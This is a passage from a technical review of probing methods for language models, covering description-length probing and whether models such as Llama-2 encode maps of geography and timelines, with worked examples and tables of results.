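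$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1\log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

Here the bits needed to describe the probe are counted implicitly in the early blocks, which take many bits to encode because the probe has been trained on few labels. Voita and Titov started with 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled the amount each time.

### Real and random tags

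They tested both codes on Hewitt and Liang's task, using ELMo activations and an MLP probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 consists of ELMo's context-free word vectors. Accuracies are in percent and code lengths in kilobits.

| Layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, random | Variational, real | Variational, random | Online, real | Online, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 | 173 | 302 |
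| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones. This is less strange than it looks, because these vectors don't contain the context that decides an ambiguous word's real tag. The code for the random tags is still 1.6 times as long, since the probe has to store so much more to predict them. (The paper calls the random codes at least twice as long, which is true only of the other two layers.)

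Training with the variational code also removes units that save fewer bits than it takes to describe them. At layer 0, the probe for real tags kept 33 units in its first hidden layer and 49 in its second, while the probe for random tags kept 214 and 137. At layer 1, the probe for real tags kept 55 and 35, and the probe for random tags kept 272 and 260. Training therefore determines the probe's size, whereas Hewitt and Liang had to try several sizes to find a suitably small probe.

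Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe settings, using one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. At layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of the ten. The variational code was shorter for the real tags in all ten, at 159 to 163 kilobits against 254 to 336 for the random tags. So the code-length ranking and the length for real tags are stable, but the length for random tags still depends quite a lot on the probe.

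Description length also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. When Voita and Titov replaced ELMo's layers above the word vectors with random ones, part-of-speech accuracy at the first layer fell only from 97.8 to 95.7, while the online code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits. The online and variational codes mostly agree, but they differ on coreference (deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing) at the second layer. The variational code is slightly shorter for the untrained network, at 54.3 against 56.8 kilobits, while the online code is clearly shorter for the trained one. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, found a much larger disagreement for image classifiers, where the variational code compressed the labels poorly although the online code compressed them well. Voita and Titov suspect that the particular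 variational method caused this disagreement.

### From tags to coordinates

Most uses of the method involve categories. For instance, *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) used the online code to measure how well an explanation of a model's answer predicts whether the answer came from the supplied text or from memory. No published study of coordinate or date probes seems to report a description length. *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (2024) probed models of many sizes on the 2023 world places and, like most of this literature, used the R² of ridge probes.

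The closest case is a test for signal frequency. In *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026) probed Chronos-Bolt, an Amazon model that forecasts time series, with sine waves of 2 to 250 Hz. They turned frequency into seven yes-or-no tasks by repeatedly splitting the range. In the model's internal layers, the online code compressed the answers almost completely, while random answers took more than the one bit each needed to record coin flips. In all but one of the tasks, accuracy dropped near the dividing frequency. Cutting latitude into bands would have the same drawback, and would also count placing a town one degree across a border as the same error as placing it on the wrong continent.

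It is better to let the probe predict a bell curve for each place, with its center at the predicted latitude ŷ and a spread s that the probe also learns. *Continual Learning from the Perspective of Compression* (2020) describes the general recipe of fitting a distribution to the earlier observations and using it to encode the next one. A bell curve gives a density, however, and a density at an exact value isn't yet a code length, as *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) points out for the parameters of a model. The sender and receiver therefore agree to round latitudes to steps of δ, perhaps a tenth of a degree. If δ is small, a place then costs about

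$$\log_2\frac{s\sqrt{2\pi}}{\delta} + \frac{(y-\hat y)^2}{2s^2\ln 2}$$

bits. When s matches the root-mean-square error on new places, the probe is calibrated and the average cost is $\log_2(s\sqrt{2\pi e}/\delta)$. Always guessing the mean costs the same with the spread of the latitudes themselves, σ, in place of s. The rounding step cancels in the difference, so each place saves

$$\log_2\frac{\sigma}{s} = \frac12\log_2\frac{1}{1-R^2}$$

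bits, where R² is the held-out score on that block. For a calibrated probe, the online code is therefore a sum of transformed held-out scores at growing training sizes. Whatever it adds to a single R² comes from the learning curve.

The table works this out for 8,000 places whose latitudes have a spread of 30 degrees. The errors are made up.

| Places already sent | Places in the next block | Error (degrees) | Held-out R² | Bits saved per place | Bits saved |
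|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 585 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 12 | 0.84 | 1.32 | 2,644 |
| 4,000 | 4,000 | 9 | 0.91 | 1.74 | 6,948 |

The total saving is about 10,200 bits for latitude, and longitude needs a separate code. A probe with 9-degree errors from the first place on would have saved 13,900 bits, so the probe lost about 3,700 bits of that saving while it was learning. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) proposes a measure of this kind, surplus description length, which counts only the bits above a loss the researcher considers good enough.

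Voita and Titov instead estimate the probe's description length by subtracting the fully trained probe's code length for its training labels from the online code length. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that this difference is, on average, an upper bound on the description length of the trained parameters when a model fits its training data almost perfectly. A ridge probe trained on 31,668 places fits far less closely, so the theorem only loosely supports using this estimate for coordinates.

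The choice of what to subtract determines whether memorized places count toward the result. Suppose the final probe in the example has errors of 6 degrees on its training places and 9 on new ones, with the spread matched to the errors in each case. Subtracting the loss on the training places then leaves about 8,400 bits, while subtracting the loss on new places leaves 3,700. The additional 4,700 bits come from fitting individual places, which doesn't help with new ones. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the loss on held-out data and shows that random labels then leave an expected excess of zero, even if the model memorizes them. Neither version distinguishes learning where countries are from learning which direction in the activations is north, because both kinds of learning improve predictions for new places.

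Memorization can also lengthen the code by making the spread, s, too small. A probe that has partly memorized its training places might have errors of 3 degrees on them and 9 degrees on new places. If researchers set s from the training errors, each new place takes about 4.2 bits more to encode than it would with the right spread, and the code becomes longer than one that always guesses the mean. They should instead set s from leave-one-out errors or from a separate set of places.

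### The code that ridge regression already contains

Ridge regression has a Bayesian counterpart that provides a code without blocks. Suppose the weights come from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance τ², and the latitudes (with their mean subtracted) deviate from the weighted sum by random noise with variance v. The most probable weights are then exactly the ridge solution with λ = v/τ². Averaging the probability of the labels over all possible weights gives the marginal likelihood, also called the evidence. Its negative logarithm is a code length, apart from the rounding step:

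$$-\log_2 p(y\mid A) = \frac n2\log_2(2\pi v) + \frac{\min_w\left(\|y-Aw\|^2+\lambda\|w\|^2\right)}{2v\ln 2} + \frac12\sum_j\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{s_j^2}{\lambda}\right)$$

The middle term contains the quantity that ridge minimizes. The last term adds bits for each direction the probe could use, where $s_j^2$ is the direction's squared singular value. For the five directions in the earlier ridge example, with squared singular values from 1,000 down to 0.1 and λ = 10, it adds 3.3, 1.7, 0.5, 0.07 and 0.01 bits.

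This is also an online code in which each block is one place. The probability of all the labels equals the probability of the first, times that of the second given the first, and so on. Each prediction is a bell curve centred on the current ridge prediction, and the curve is wider for activations unlike those seen so far. The product is the same whatever order the places come in, so the total code length is too.

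In *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) score probes by the evidence, which they note is equivalent to description length for a probabilistic model. They choose the best probe for each set of activations, including its depth and weight penalty, and then compare the activations using those probes' scores. Across 28 language tasks, random vectors never scored higher than trained ones. Linear probes overfitted when the penalty was too weak, and the best linear probe for English parts of speech had many weights close to zero. For a coordinate probe, the evidence could be used to choose λ from the training data alone, as leave-one-out error is, but the evidence relies more on the bell-curve assumptions.

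### A table of countries costs very little

Description length matters little for the dispute about maps, because storing the positions of countries takes few bits. Suppose the activations reveal which country a place is in, and the probe supplies a table with the latitude and longitude of 200 countries. At 10 bits per number, the table takes 4,000 bits. Ten bits are precise enough, since they divide the 360 degrees of longitude into steps of about a third of a degree.

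If the table explains 96% of the variance, it saves 2.32 bits per coordinate, or about 147,000 bits for 31,700 places. The table itself uses up less than 3% of this. Even if it explained only half the variance, it would save 31,700 bits, about eight times what it costs. **Description length therefore hardly penalizes a probe for learning where countries are.**

Description length rules out a table of every place, as a held-out score already does. At the same precision, such a table takes 634,000 bits, the same number needed to send the rounded coordinates directly. In an online code, the entries for places already sent would not help encode the next block.

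A country's entry in the table takes 20 bits and saves 4.6 bits per place, so including it shortens the total description if the country has at least five places. Learning the table online also takes little data. Donoway and colleagues compare this kind of learning to collecting a full set of coupons by drawing them at random. With 200 equally common countries, it takes about 1,180 places on average to see each country at least once, which is under 4% of the data. Real countries differ greatly in how many places they contribute, so the rarest would appear much later, but this would affect few places.

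If the activations contained a real, flat map, the probe could in principle be described in even fewer bits. It would need two weights and a constant per coordinate, which is 60 bits at the same precision. But the 3,940 bits saved amount to only 0.06 bits per number. A country table with errors of 6.0 degrees would have the same total length as a map with errors of about 6.3 degrees, so a small difference in accuracy could easily hide the difference in the length of the probe's description.

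The contrast is much sharper with less data. For 1,000 places, the country table saves about 4,600 bits but takes 4,000 to describe, a net saving of only about 600, while the map would save nearly all of the 4,600. The early part of a learning curve is therefore the most informative. A probe that predicts well after seeing a hundred places can't have learned 200 separate positions, although it could have learned the positions of a dozen large regions.

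Slow learning doesn't show that a map is absent. The figure of 60 bits is for an activation that consists only of the map, whereas a probe on Llama-2-7B has to find the map among 4,096 dimensions. If activations varied equally in all directions and a linear probe could explain 90% of the variance, the best λ would be about 455, as before. With 31,700 places, the Bayesian code would then need about 3 bits per direction to learn the weights, or roughly 12,000 bits per coordinate. Finding a good map could therefore take several times as many bits as the whole country table. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so they would require fewer bits, but a long code could still mean that a map is faint rather than missing.

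Comparing with shuffled countries would cancel some of this. For a fixed λ, the number of bits added for directions depends only on the activations, so it is the same for true and random country positions. If the activations contain both a country code and a map, selectivity in R² is close to 0, as in the earlier toy example. But the probe should need fewer labels to learn the true positions, because the map already provides them, so their description length should be shorter by up to a few thousand bits. With a country code alone, the two description lengths would be about equal. Nobody seems to have tried this comparison. A shorter description length for the true positions would show that the activations contain more geography than the names of countries, but it wouldn't prove that there is a map, since features shared by neighboring countries, such as language or religion, would also speed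 up learning.

### How much depends on the researcher's choices

The number of bits depends on both the activations and the prior, which is the distribution of weights agreed on in advance. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) object that this dependence on the prior is unavoidable and that a researcher can "hack" it to favor certain probes. For example, if the sender and receiver both own an atlas, the table of true country positions takes no bits to send, and only a table of false positions would have to be transmitted. A bell-curve prior centered on zero avoids this, because true and shuffled country positions then take the same number of bits.

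A code that transmits the table explicitly also requires a choice of precision. Ten bits per country position is arbitrary, and Yang and colleagues note that the chosen precision affects the trade-off between the bits needed to describe the model and the bits needed to describe its errors. The Bayesian code sets the precision automatically. If every country had the same number of places, it would use about 6 bits per number in this example, or 2,400 bits in all, which would make the country table's description even shorter.

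The online code has no explicit prior, but it depends on the training procedure. Donoway and colleagues consider this an advantage, because procedures differ in how efficiently they extract information. For coordinate probes, this dependence can also reveal a badly tuned penalty. In the worked example, the sender encodes the last block with a probe trained on 4,000 places. If that probe were unpenalized and used on Llama-2-7B, it would be close to the peak at n = d, where the earlier calculation gave a held-out R² of −3.3. Instead of saving 6,900 bits on the block, it would then need about 4,200 more bits than guessing the mean, which would cancel all the savings from earlier blocks.

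The order of the examples also affects the description length, unless the researcher uses the exact Bayesian code. Random shuffling makes the length vary somewhat without changing its expected value, so Donoway and colleagues recommend using the same order in every comparison or averaging over several orders. An alphabetical list of names could give quite a different result. So could a list sorted by country, because the probe would often be tested on countries that were not in its training data.

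The amount of data can even reverse a ranking. Whitney and colleagues show this with two representations, one that gives a quick but imperfect answer and another that allows a perfect answer once there is enough data. Suppose one model's activations contain a strong country signal that quickly brings R² to 0.90, where it stays, while another's contain a fainter map that eventually brings it to 0.95. From then on, each additional place takes half a bit less per coordinate to encode with the map. If the map's total description length is 5,000 bits greater per coordinate at that point, the two totals become equal after another 10,000 places. A study with fewer places would rank the first model higher. Publishing the whole learning curve is therefore better than publishing only the total.

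### Accuracy against complexity

Any single score fixes how much accuracy counts relative to complexity. *Pareto Probing* avoids this by plotting accuracy against complexity for many probes and keeping those that no other probe beats on both. These probes form the Pareto frontier, and the area under it summarizes how good the activations are across the whole range of complexity. The paper measures complexity in several ways, including the rank of the weight matrix, the sum of its singular values, and how accurately a probe fits shuffled labels on its training data.

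If only simple probes counted, the best representation for part-of-speech tagging would be one that merely identifies the word. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, word identities and fastText vectors together beat BERT at every level of probe complexity, measured by the sum of singular values. Looking up each word's tag in the training data was 72% to 87% accurate, depending on the language. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the task is too easy to show what BERT encodes. They recommend parsing whole sentences, where looking up single words isn't enough. On English parsing, BERT's area under the frontier was 0.57, against 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for word identities.

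Some of this carries over to coordinates. Rank isn't useful, because a linear probe for latitude and longitude has two outputs, so its rank is at most 2. But researchers can plot held-out R² against the effective degrees of freedom as λ varies, or against the number of principal components, as Gurnee and Tegmark did. A country code would look good on such a plot for the same reason that word identity looks good for tags. The counterpart of parsing would be predicting where a place lies within its country, which a table of countries can't do.

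## Could the probe build the map from countries and centuries?

Gurnee and Tegmark raise the table of country positions as an objection to their own result, since they expect Llama-2 to have a nearly independent feature for each country. Such a table can score very well. Take the earlier probe, with weights of 46 for the French feature, 36 for the Japanese and −9 for the Peruvian. Suppose the data cover only these countries, with the same number of towns in each, and latitudes have a standard deviation of 2 degrees within France, 3 within Japan and 4 within Peru. Differences between the countries then make up 98% of the variance in latitude, so the probe's R² is 0.98 for new towns in these countries.

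Barenholtz measured how well a place's true country predicts its location in the real data, without using a language model. Predicting the average position of that country's training places gave an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, above the 0.911 of the best published linear probe. For historical figures, predicting the average year of death in the true century gave an R² that rounds to 1.00. A probe that identifies only countries or centuries, with some errors, could therefore reach any of the published linear scores on these two datasets.

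Fully independent features are an idealization. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress records of which words occur together, and found that related words often ended up with similar directions. If country features overlap in this way, a probe can learn something about Peru from examples about Bolivia.

### Leaving out a country

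If the features were independent, the probe would fail on any country missing from its training data. Without Peru, a ridge probe with a very light penalty fits the example with a constant of 41, a French weight of 5 and a Japanese weight of −5. No training town has the Peruvian feature, so its weight stays at zero and the probe predicts 41 degrees north, the latitude of Naples, for every Peruvian town. If the activations encoded latitude along a single direction, the probe could learn that direction's scale from France and Japan and would place Peru correctly.

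Gurnee and Tegmark ran this test on all six datasets, leaving out one country, state, borough, century, decade or year at a time. They report the proximity error, which is the fraction of entities whose predictions lie closer to the target's true position than the target's own prediction does. This measure accounts for the uneven density of places, since an error of 500 km matters much more on the US East Coast than in Siberia. With 10,000 places, a proximity error of 0.071 means that 710 places have predictions closer than the target's own. Random predictions give 0.5.

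| Dataset | Block left out | 7B, block in training | 7B, block left out | 70B, block in training | 70B, block left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | country | 0.071 | 0.170 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | state | 0.144 | 0.192 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | borough | 0.331 | 0.473 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | century | 0.129 | 0.133 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | decade | 0.147 | 0.158 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
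| News headlines | year | 0.258 | 0.264 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

Leaving out the block more than doubles the error for world places but hardly changes it for historical figures. The 70B model is only slightly better than the 7B model on left-out countries, although its ordinary R² is higher.

Gurnee and Tegmark call the held-out results clearly better than random, but random's error of 0.5 is a lenient standard. A probe that always put a held-out entity in the middle of the data, and predicted all the others correctly, would have an average proximity error of 0.375 for dates spread evenly along a line and about 0.29 for places spread evenly over a disc. The error for missing centuries is only 0.119, so the features for different centuries can't be independent. The world result is also better than guessing the middle, but New York's error of 0.433 is hard to distinguish from no generalization at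 all.

Continent-level information could explain the world result, though. If a probe identified only a place's continent and guessed at random among that continent's places, about half of those places would have predictions closer to the true location. In the data that Barenholtz used, the continents' shares of places range from 7% for Africa to 31% for the Americas, so the proximity error would be roughly 0.04 to 0.15. The probes did slightly worse than that on missing countries. The comparison is rough, because continents aren't compact and the averages weight countries equally, but it suggests that an error of 0.164 doesn't require a detailed map.

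### Right direction, wrong place

Gurnee and Tegmark also plotted where the probe placed each missing country. It tended to get the direction from the center of the training data right, but not the exact location. They take this as weak evidence that the model has learned the countries' relative positions and that the probe memorizes "the transformation from model coordinates to human coordinates".

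The second half of this reading is puzzling, because if one linear transformation turned the model's coordinates into degrees, the probe could learn it from the other countries and it would work for the missing one too. The fit must therefore use something specific to each country.

The map could be faint compared with the country features. Suppose each of 200 countries has its own feature of strength 1, while a shared latitude direction has a strength of only 0.1 per standard deviation of latitude. A ridge probe spreads its weight over all the features that help it predict latitude. With a very light penalty, it gets two thirds of each country's deviation from the average latitude from the map and the rest from the country's own feature. For a country left out of training, the probe can use only the map's part, so it places the country two thirds of the way from the average latitude to the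 true one. If the average is 30 degrees north and Peru is left out, the probe places Peru at 4 degrees north instead of 9 degrees south.

The same thing can happen without a map. Suppose Peru, Ecuador and Bolivia each have their own feature and share an Andean one, all equally strong. The probe trains on Ecuador (2 degrees south) and Bolivia (17 degrees south). The smallest weights that fit both exactly are −26.3 for the Andean feature, −5.7 for Ecuador and −20.7 for Bolivia. A Peruvian town has the Andean feature and a Peruvian one, which was absent from training and so has zero weight. The probe therefore places the town at 30 − 26.3, again about 4 degrees north.

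We therefore can't use plots of missing countries to distinguish a faint map from a set of regional features. Gurnee and Tegmark leave this alternative open, noting that there could be a hierarchy of features that don't follow country or decade boundaries. With enough levels, such a hierarchy would be close to the mesh they expect to find.

They also trained probes with whole types of entity left out, in case the model stores the latitudes of cities and those of lakes along unrelated directions. For the 70B model, the average proximity error rose from 0.113 to 0.147 on world places and stayed at 0.149 on historical figures. It rose much more on songs, films and books, from 0.159 to 0.271. They note that the rank correlation for these works stayed high, so the predictions were mostly in the right order but shifted, as expected if the types have different average dates. The world result shows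 that the probe uses something that cities and natural landmarks share, but this could be a feature for a country such as France, which would be active for French lakes as well as French towns.

### Leaving out a continent

A probe passed a test like this in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026). Park trained small transformers on geometric questions about 5,075 real cities, such as how far apart two of them are. The cities appeared only as code numbers, so the models never saw a name, a country or a coordinate. Park also invented 100 cities in the middle of the Atlantic and called them Atlantis. When the models' training data included Atlantis from the start, a linear probe fitted without Atlantis placed its cities as accurately as any others.

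The result was very different when Park added Atlantis afterwards by fine-tuning. The probe's errors on Atlantis were nearly ten times as large when the fine-tuning included questions about distance as when it used other kinds of question. A probe can therefore score poorly on a left-out region because of how the model learned about that region, even if the rest of the model's map is good. Atlantis was also a fairly easy test, since it has training cities on both sides.

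Barenholtz ran a harder test on the 2023 places, leaving out one continent at a time. Over all five continents, R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude with Llama-2-7B, and −0.31 and −0.74 with Pythia-2.8B. Every other representation in the study, including several kinds of word vector, also had negative scores. The table gives the median errors for Llama-2-7B.

| Continent left out | Latitude error (degrees) | Longitude error (degrees) |
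|---|---|---|
| Africa | 19.5 | 16.9 |
| Americas | 26.6 | 152.5 |
| Asia | 6.5 | 70.3 |
| Europe | 34.4 | 23.6 |
| Oceania | 54.4 | 147.8 |
| None (random split) | 3 | 8 |

The enormous longitude errors say less than they seem to. Without the Americas, the training data contain almost no western longitudes, so the probe has to extrapolate. Even a perfect globe would fail this test. Suppose the activations held each place's exact position in three-dimensional space, and the training places lay along the equator between 0 and 150 degrees east. The best linear probe for longitude is then

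$$\hat{y} = 75 + 68\,\sin(\text{longitude} - 75)$$

in degrees. It works reasonably well within that range, but puts a place at 90 degrees west at about 57 degrees east, which is 147 degrees off. Longitude wraps around and a linear probe can't.

The latitude errors are stronger evidence against a shared direction for north. When Europe is held out, the training data still include Canada and the northern United States, which cover most of Europe's latitudes. Yet the probe's median latitude error for Europe is 34 degrees, about the difference between Paris and Dakar. The error for Oceania is even larger, although South America and southern Africa cover many of its latitudes. If a direction for north worked equally well on every continent and dominated the probe, these errors would be much smaller. A weak direction is still possible, for the same reason as before.

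Together, the two sets of results fit a model with many overlapping regional features, or one with a map encoded too weakly for the probe to rely on. A missing country still has neighbors in the training data, but a missing continent has very few.

The evidence is stronger for dates. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods with equal numbers of people and left out one period at a time. Pythia and Llama-2 had a positive R² (0.11 and 0.19), while the word vectors had a negative one. The earliest and latest periods require extrapolation, and Llama-2's median errors there were 509 and 337 years. For people who died between 1600 and 1814, its median error was 97 years, compared with 101 years for all figures under a random split. Always guessing the average of the other periods would have missed by more than 300 years. The activations therefore share some structure across neighboring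 centuries that a probe can interpolate. That structure could be a timeline or a series of overlapping features for periods, though with enough features the difference is mostly one of wording.

### How much do word vectors predict?

Leaving out blocks tests how well the probe generalizes. Another approach is to give the same probe a much simpler representation and see how much of the score remains.

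Liétard and colleagues did this in 2021 with Word2Vec, which gives each word one fixed vector whatever the context. With an MLP probe, Word2Vec reduced the error on city coordinates by 67% relative to shuffled labels, more than any of the five language models they tested. With a linear probe, it came second to the larger BERT. Average errors were 2,500 to 5,000 km, which they describe as relatively accurate by continent but not precise. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that the language models did poorly because they were small, with at most 345 million parameters. But they didn't test word vectors on their own datasets, which are much larger.

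Barenholtz filled this gap for world places and historical figures, using three sets of static embeddings with 300 numbers per word. He represented each name as the plain average of its words' vectors. Held-out R² was 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, depending on the embedding.

Averaging word vectors gives two people with the same name the same vector, and it doesn't represent "Trinidad and Tobago" as a single place. Barenholtz therefore added Wikipedia2Vec, which learns one vector per Wikipedia article from the words around links to it and from the articles it is linked with. These vectors are still static, but each represents one particular place or person. The table's comparison uses only entities that have such a vector.

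| Representation | Places, R² (latitude / longitude) | Places, median error (km) | Figures, R² | Figures, median error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText, averaged words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 | 0.62 | 160 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

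For year of death, the entity vectors beat Pythia, and their R² was indistinguishable from Llama-2's in the study. For places, they match Pythia, and their R² is about 0.11 lower than Llama-2's. A high R² on these datasets therefore doesn't require a network that processes the name, provided the name has already been matched to its entity by other means.

That proviso matters because working this out is part of a language model's task. The entity vectors also come from the same source as the place names, Wikipedia, and only 89% of places and 63% of figures have a vector. Barenholtz presents the vectors as an existence proof, not as a fair competitor to Llama-2.

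The entity vectors also match Pythia less closely than R² suggests. The two have nearly the same R² for places, but Pythia's median error is less than half as large. R² depends on squared errors, so presumably Pythia puts most places fairly close and a few very far off, while the entity vectors are moderately wrong about most of them.

Processing inside the language model adds a lot. Averaging Llama-2's input vectors over all the tokens of a name gave scores of 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, no better than ordinary word vectors. By layer 24, both scores were 0.88 on the same places.

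### Choosing what to compare with

Garg's spelling baseline, described earlier, asks for even less than word vectors do. It accounts for roughly half to two thirds of the probes' raw R² on world and US places. To express what the language model adds, Garg divides the improvement over the baseline by the largest improvement possible:

$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{baseline}}}{1 - R^2_{\text{baseline}}}$$

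For world and US places, U is between 0.63 and 0.77 across the 7B and 70B models, so the probes recover most of what spelling leaves unexplained. With the 70B model, U is 0.86 for songs, films and books, 0.58 for historical figures and 0.54 for headlines. These shares are approximate. They are too low because no probe could reach 1, but a better predictor based on spelling would reduce them.

The same formula works with any baseline, and the answer depends heavily on which one a researcher picks. The next table applies it to Llama-2-7B and world places, averaging latitude and longitude. (The sets of test places differ slightly from row to row.)

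| Baseline | Baseline's R² | Llama-2-7B's R² | Share of the remainder recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 0.61 | 0.88 | 70% |
| fastText, averaged words | 0.61 | 0.90 | 73% |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity | 0.79 | 0.90 | 50% |
| True country's average position | 0.97 | 0.88 | below the baseline |

The 70% in the first row could reflect either a map or a list of countries. The last row uses the right baseline to distinguish them, but the comparison is unfair to the language model because the baseline is given the true country and the probe has to infer it. A probe that sometimes confuses France with Quebec loses more R² from those mistakes than it could gain by placing towns perfectly within France.

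Conditional probing avoids this problem. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) observe that subtracting two separate scores penalizes a representation for lacking what the baseline already has. Suppose a representation held only how far north or south of its country's average each place lies. Its R² for latitude would be at most 0.04, since 96% of the variance is between countries. Subtracting the country baseline's 0.96 would give at most −0.92, although the representation contains exactly what the baseline lacks.

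Their remedy is to give the probe both. It trains once on the baseline B joined to the representation R, and once on B joined to a string of zeros:

$$\text{gain} = \mathrm{Perf}([B; R]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B; 0])$$

Perf is the probe's score on new data. In the example, the probe gets the country's average from B and the offset from R, so R² rises from 0.96 to 1.00, a gain of 0.04.

Hewitt and colleagues used this to test whether ELMo's second layer has lower part-of-speech accuracy only because it keeps a weaker trace of the word itself, a question that the earlier work on control tasks had left open. Their baseline was ELMo's context-free word vectors. When they scored each layer and the baseline separately, the first layer added 0.20 bits of information about detailed part-of-speech tags and the second added 0.16. With conditional probing, the layers added 0.21 and 0.20 bits. Most of the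 apparent loss was therefore information that the word vectors already contained. In RoBERTa, too, part-of-speech information beyond the input vectors lasted into deeper layers than separate scoring suggested, but the results for named entities and sentiment didn't change.

For coordinates, calculating the conditional gain over word vectors gives almost the same result as subtracting the separate scores. Barenholtz found that adding static vectors to the activations raised R² by at most 0.01, so the activations already contain nearly all the useful information in the vectors. The conditional gain over GloVe, one of the three embeddings, is therefore about 0.41 for latitude and 0.35 for longitude. The two methods give very different results when the baseline is country.

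### What is left once the country is known?

Barenholtz uses within-country results to argue that Llama-2's advantage comes mostly from finding the right country. After each country's average was subtracted from both the predicted and true positions, Llama-2's correlation between the two was 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, compared with 0.20 and 0.12 for Pythia and about 0.05 for GloVe. Within centuries, no language model or averaged word vector in the main comparison had a correlation above 0.12. Replacing every prediction with the average prediction for the place's true country raised Llama-2's R² from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude, so the differences the probe predicted between places in the same country made its predictions less accurate overall.

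These correlations probably understate what the activations contain. If the probe places a French town in Quebec, the error counts as bad ordering within France. Fitting also gave little weight to the order of French towns, because it minimizes the total error and only 4% of the variance in latitude lies within countries.

Another of Barenholtz's analyses avoids both problems. It removes from the activations everything that a linear map can predict from a place's country, then fits a new probe to what is left. R² fell to 0.01 or less for both language models. A perfect map would have scored almost as low, so this is little evidence that the activations held only the country. Suppose they held the exact latitude of every town. Subtracting the French average of 46 from Toulouse's 43.6 leaves −2.4, but a town in Peru could be just as far south of its own country's average. No representation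 could score much above 0.04 for latitude after this step.

The order within countries is more informative. With Llama-2, the new probe's predictions had within-country correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The original correlations were much lower, at 0.35 and 0.23. Even with Pythia, the new correlations were 0.47 and 0.49. If the predictions are on the right scale, a correlation of 0.55 corresponds to 30% of the within-country variance, or about 1.2% of the total variance, which is consistent with the reported R² of 0.01.

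This comes close to conditional probing with the country as the baseline. For a linear probe without a penalty, the two are equivalent on the training data, because the improvement from adding the activations to a country code equals the R² of what remains of the activations after removing the country. A gain of only 0.012 is nearly a third of the possible gain. Llama-2's activations clearly contain more information about a place's location than just its country. For historical figures, the corresponding correlation within centuries was only 0.13.

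Regional features could also produce this order, since names such as "Iowa's Dallas County" include their region. To measure how much of the order is also in word vectors, Barenholtz also removed whatever static vectors could predict beyond the country. The correlations dropped to 0.46 and 0.39, compared with 0.54 and 0.52 after removing random directions with the same variance. Static vectors include the word "Iowa", so the correlations should have dropped further if explicit state names explained most of the order. The result doesn't rule out regional features that the model infers from less obvious names.

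Barenholtz concludes only that decoding scores and generalization to new names don't establish that language models have internal maps, not that the models lack them. The study's largest model is Llama-2-7B, and larger models may well represent more detail within countries. Gurnee and Tegmark's US results come closest to testing this, because they leave out states within a single country. With the 70B model, the proximity error rose from 0.121 to 0.188 when the probe's training data excluded the state. A probe that put each place in the correct third of the country, but at a random point within that third, would have an error of about 0.17.

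## Does any of the map appear without coordinate labels?

Training a probe on coordinates gives it the shape of the world, no matter which countries are held out of the training data. Some studies instead look for a layout in word vectors or activations first, and use the true coordinates only to check it.

The claim that "the probe imposes the map" can mean three things. First, it can mean that the probe chooses the axes and units. Any method has to do this, because nothing in a language model's training makes degrees from Greenwich the natural unit, and specifying them takes only a handful of numbers. Second, it can mean that the probe supplies the geometry, so that Peru lies south of France only because the labels put it there. The best evidence on this comes from methods that arrange places without seeing any coordinates. Third, it can mean that the probe picks out a direction that the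 language model never uses. Only experiments that change the activations and observe the output can settle this.

### Layouts from word similarities

Researchers recovered rough maps from text long before large language models existed. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) studied the 50 largest US cities using samples from three newspapers, each sample containing 3 to 5 million words. They gave every word a vector based on the paragraphs it appeared in, then computed the similarity between each pair of cities' vectors. Using only these similarities, multidimensional scaling placed the cities on a plane so that similar cities were close together.

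The resulting layout has arbitrary axes, so Louwerse and Zwaan fitted it to the real map by bidimensional regression. In its simplest form, this turns a city's position (u, v) in the layout into a position on the map with four numbers:

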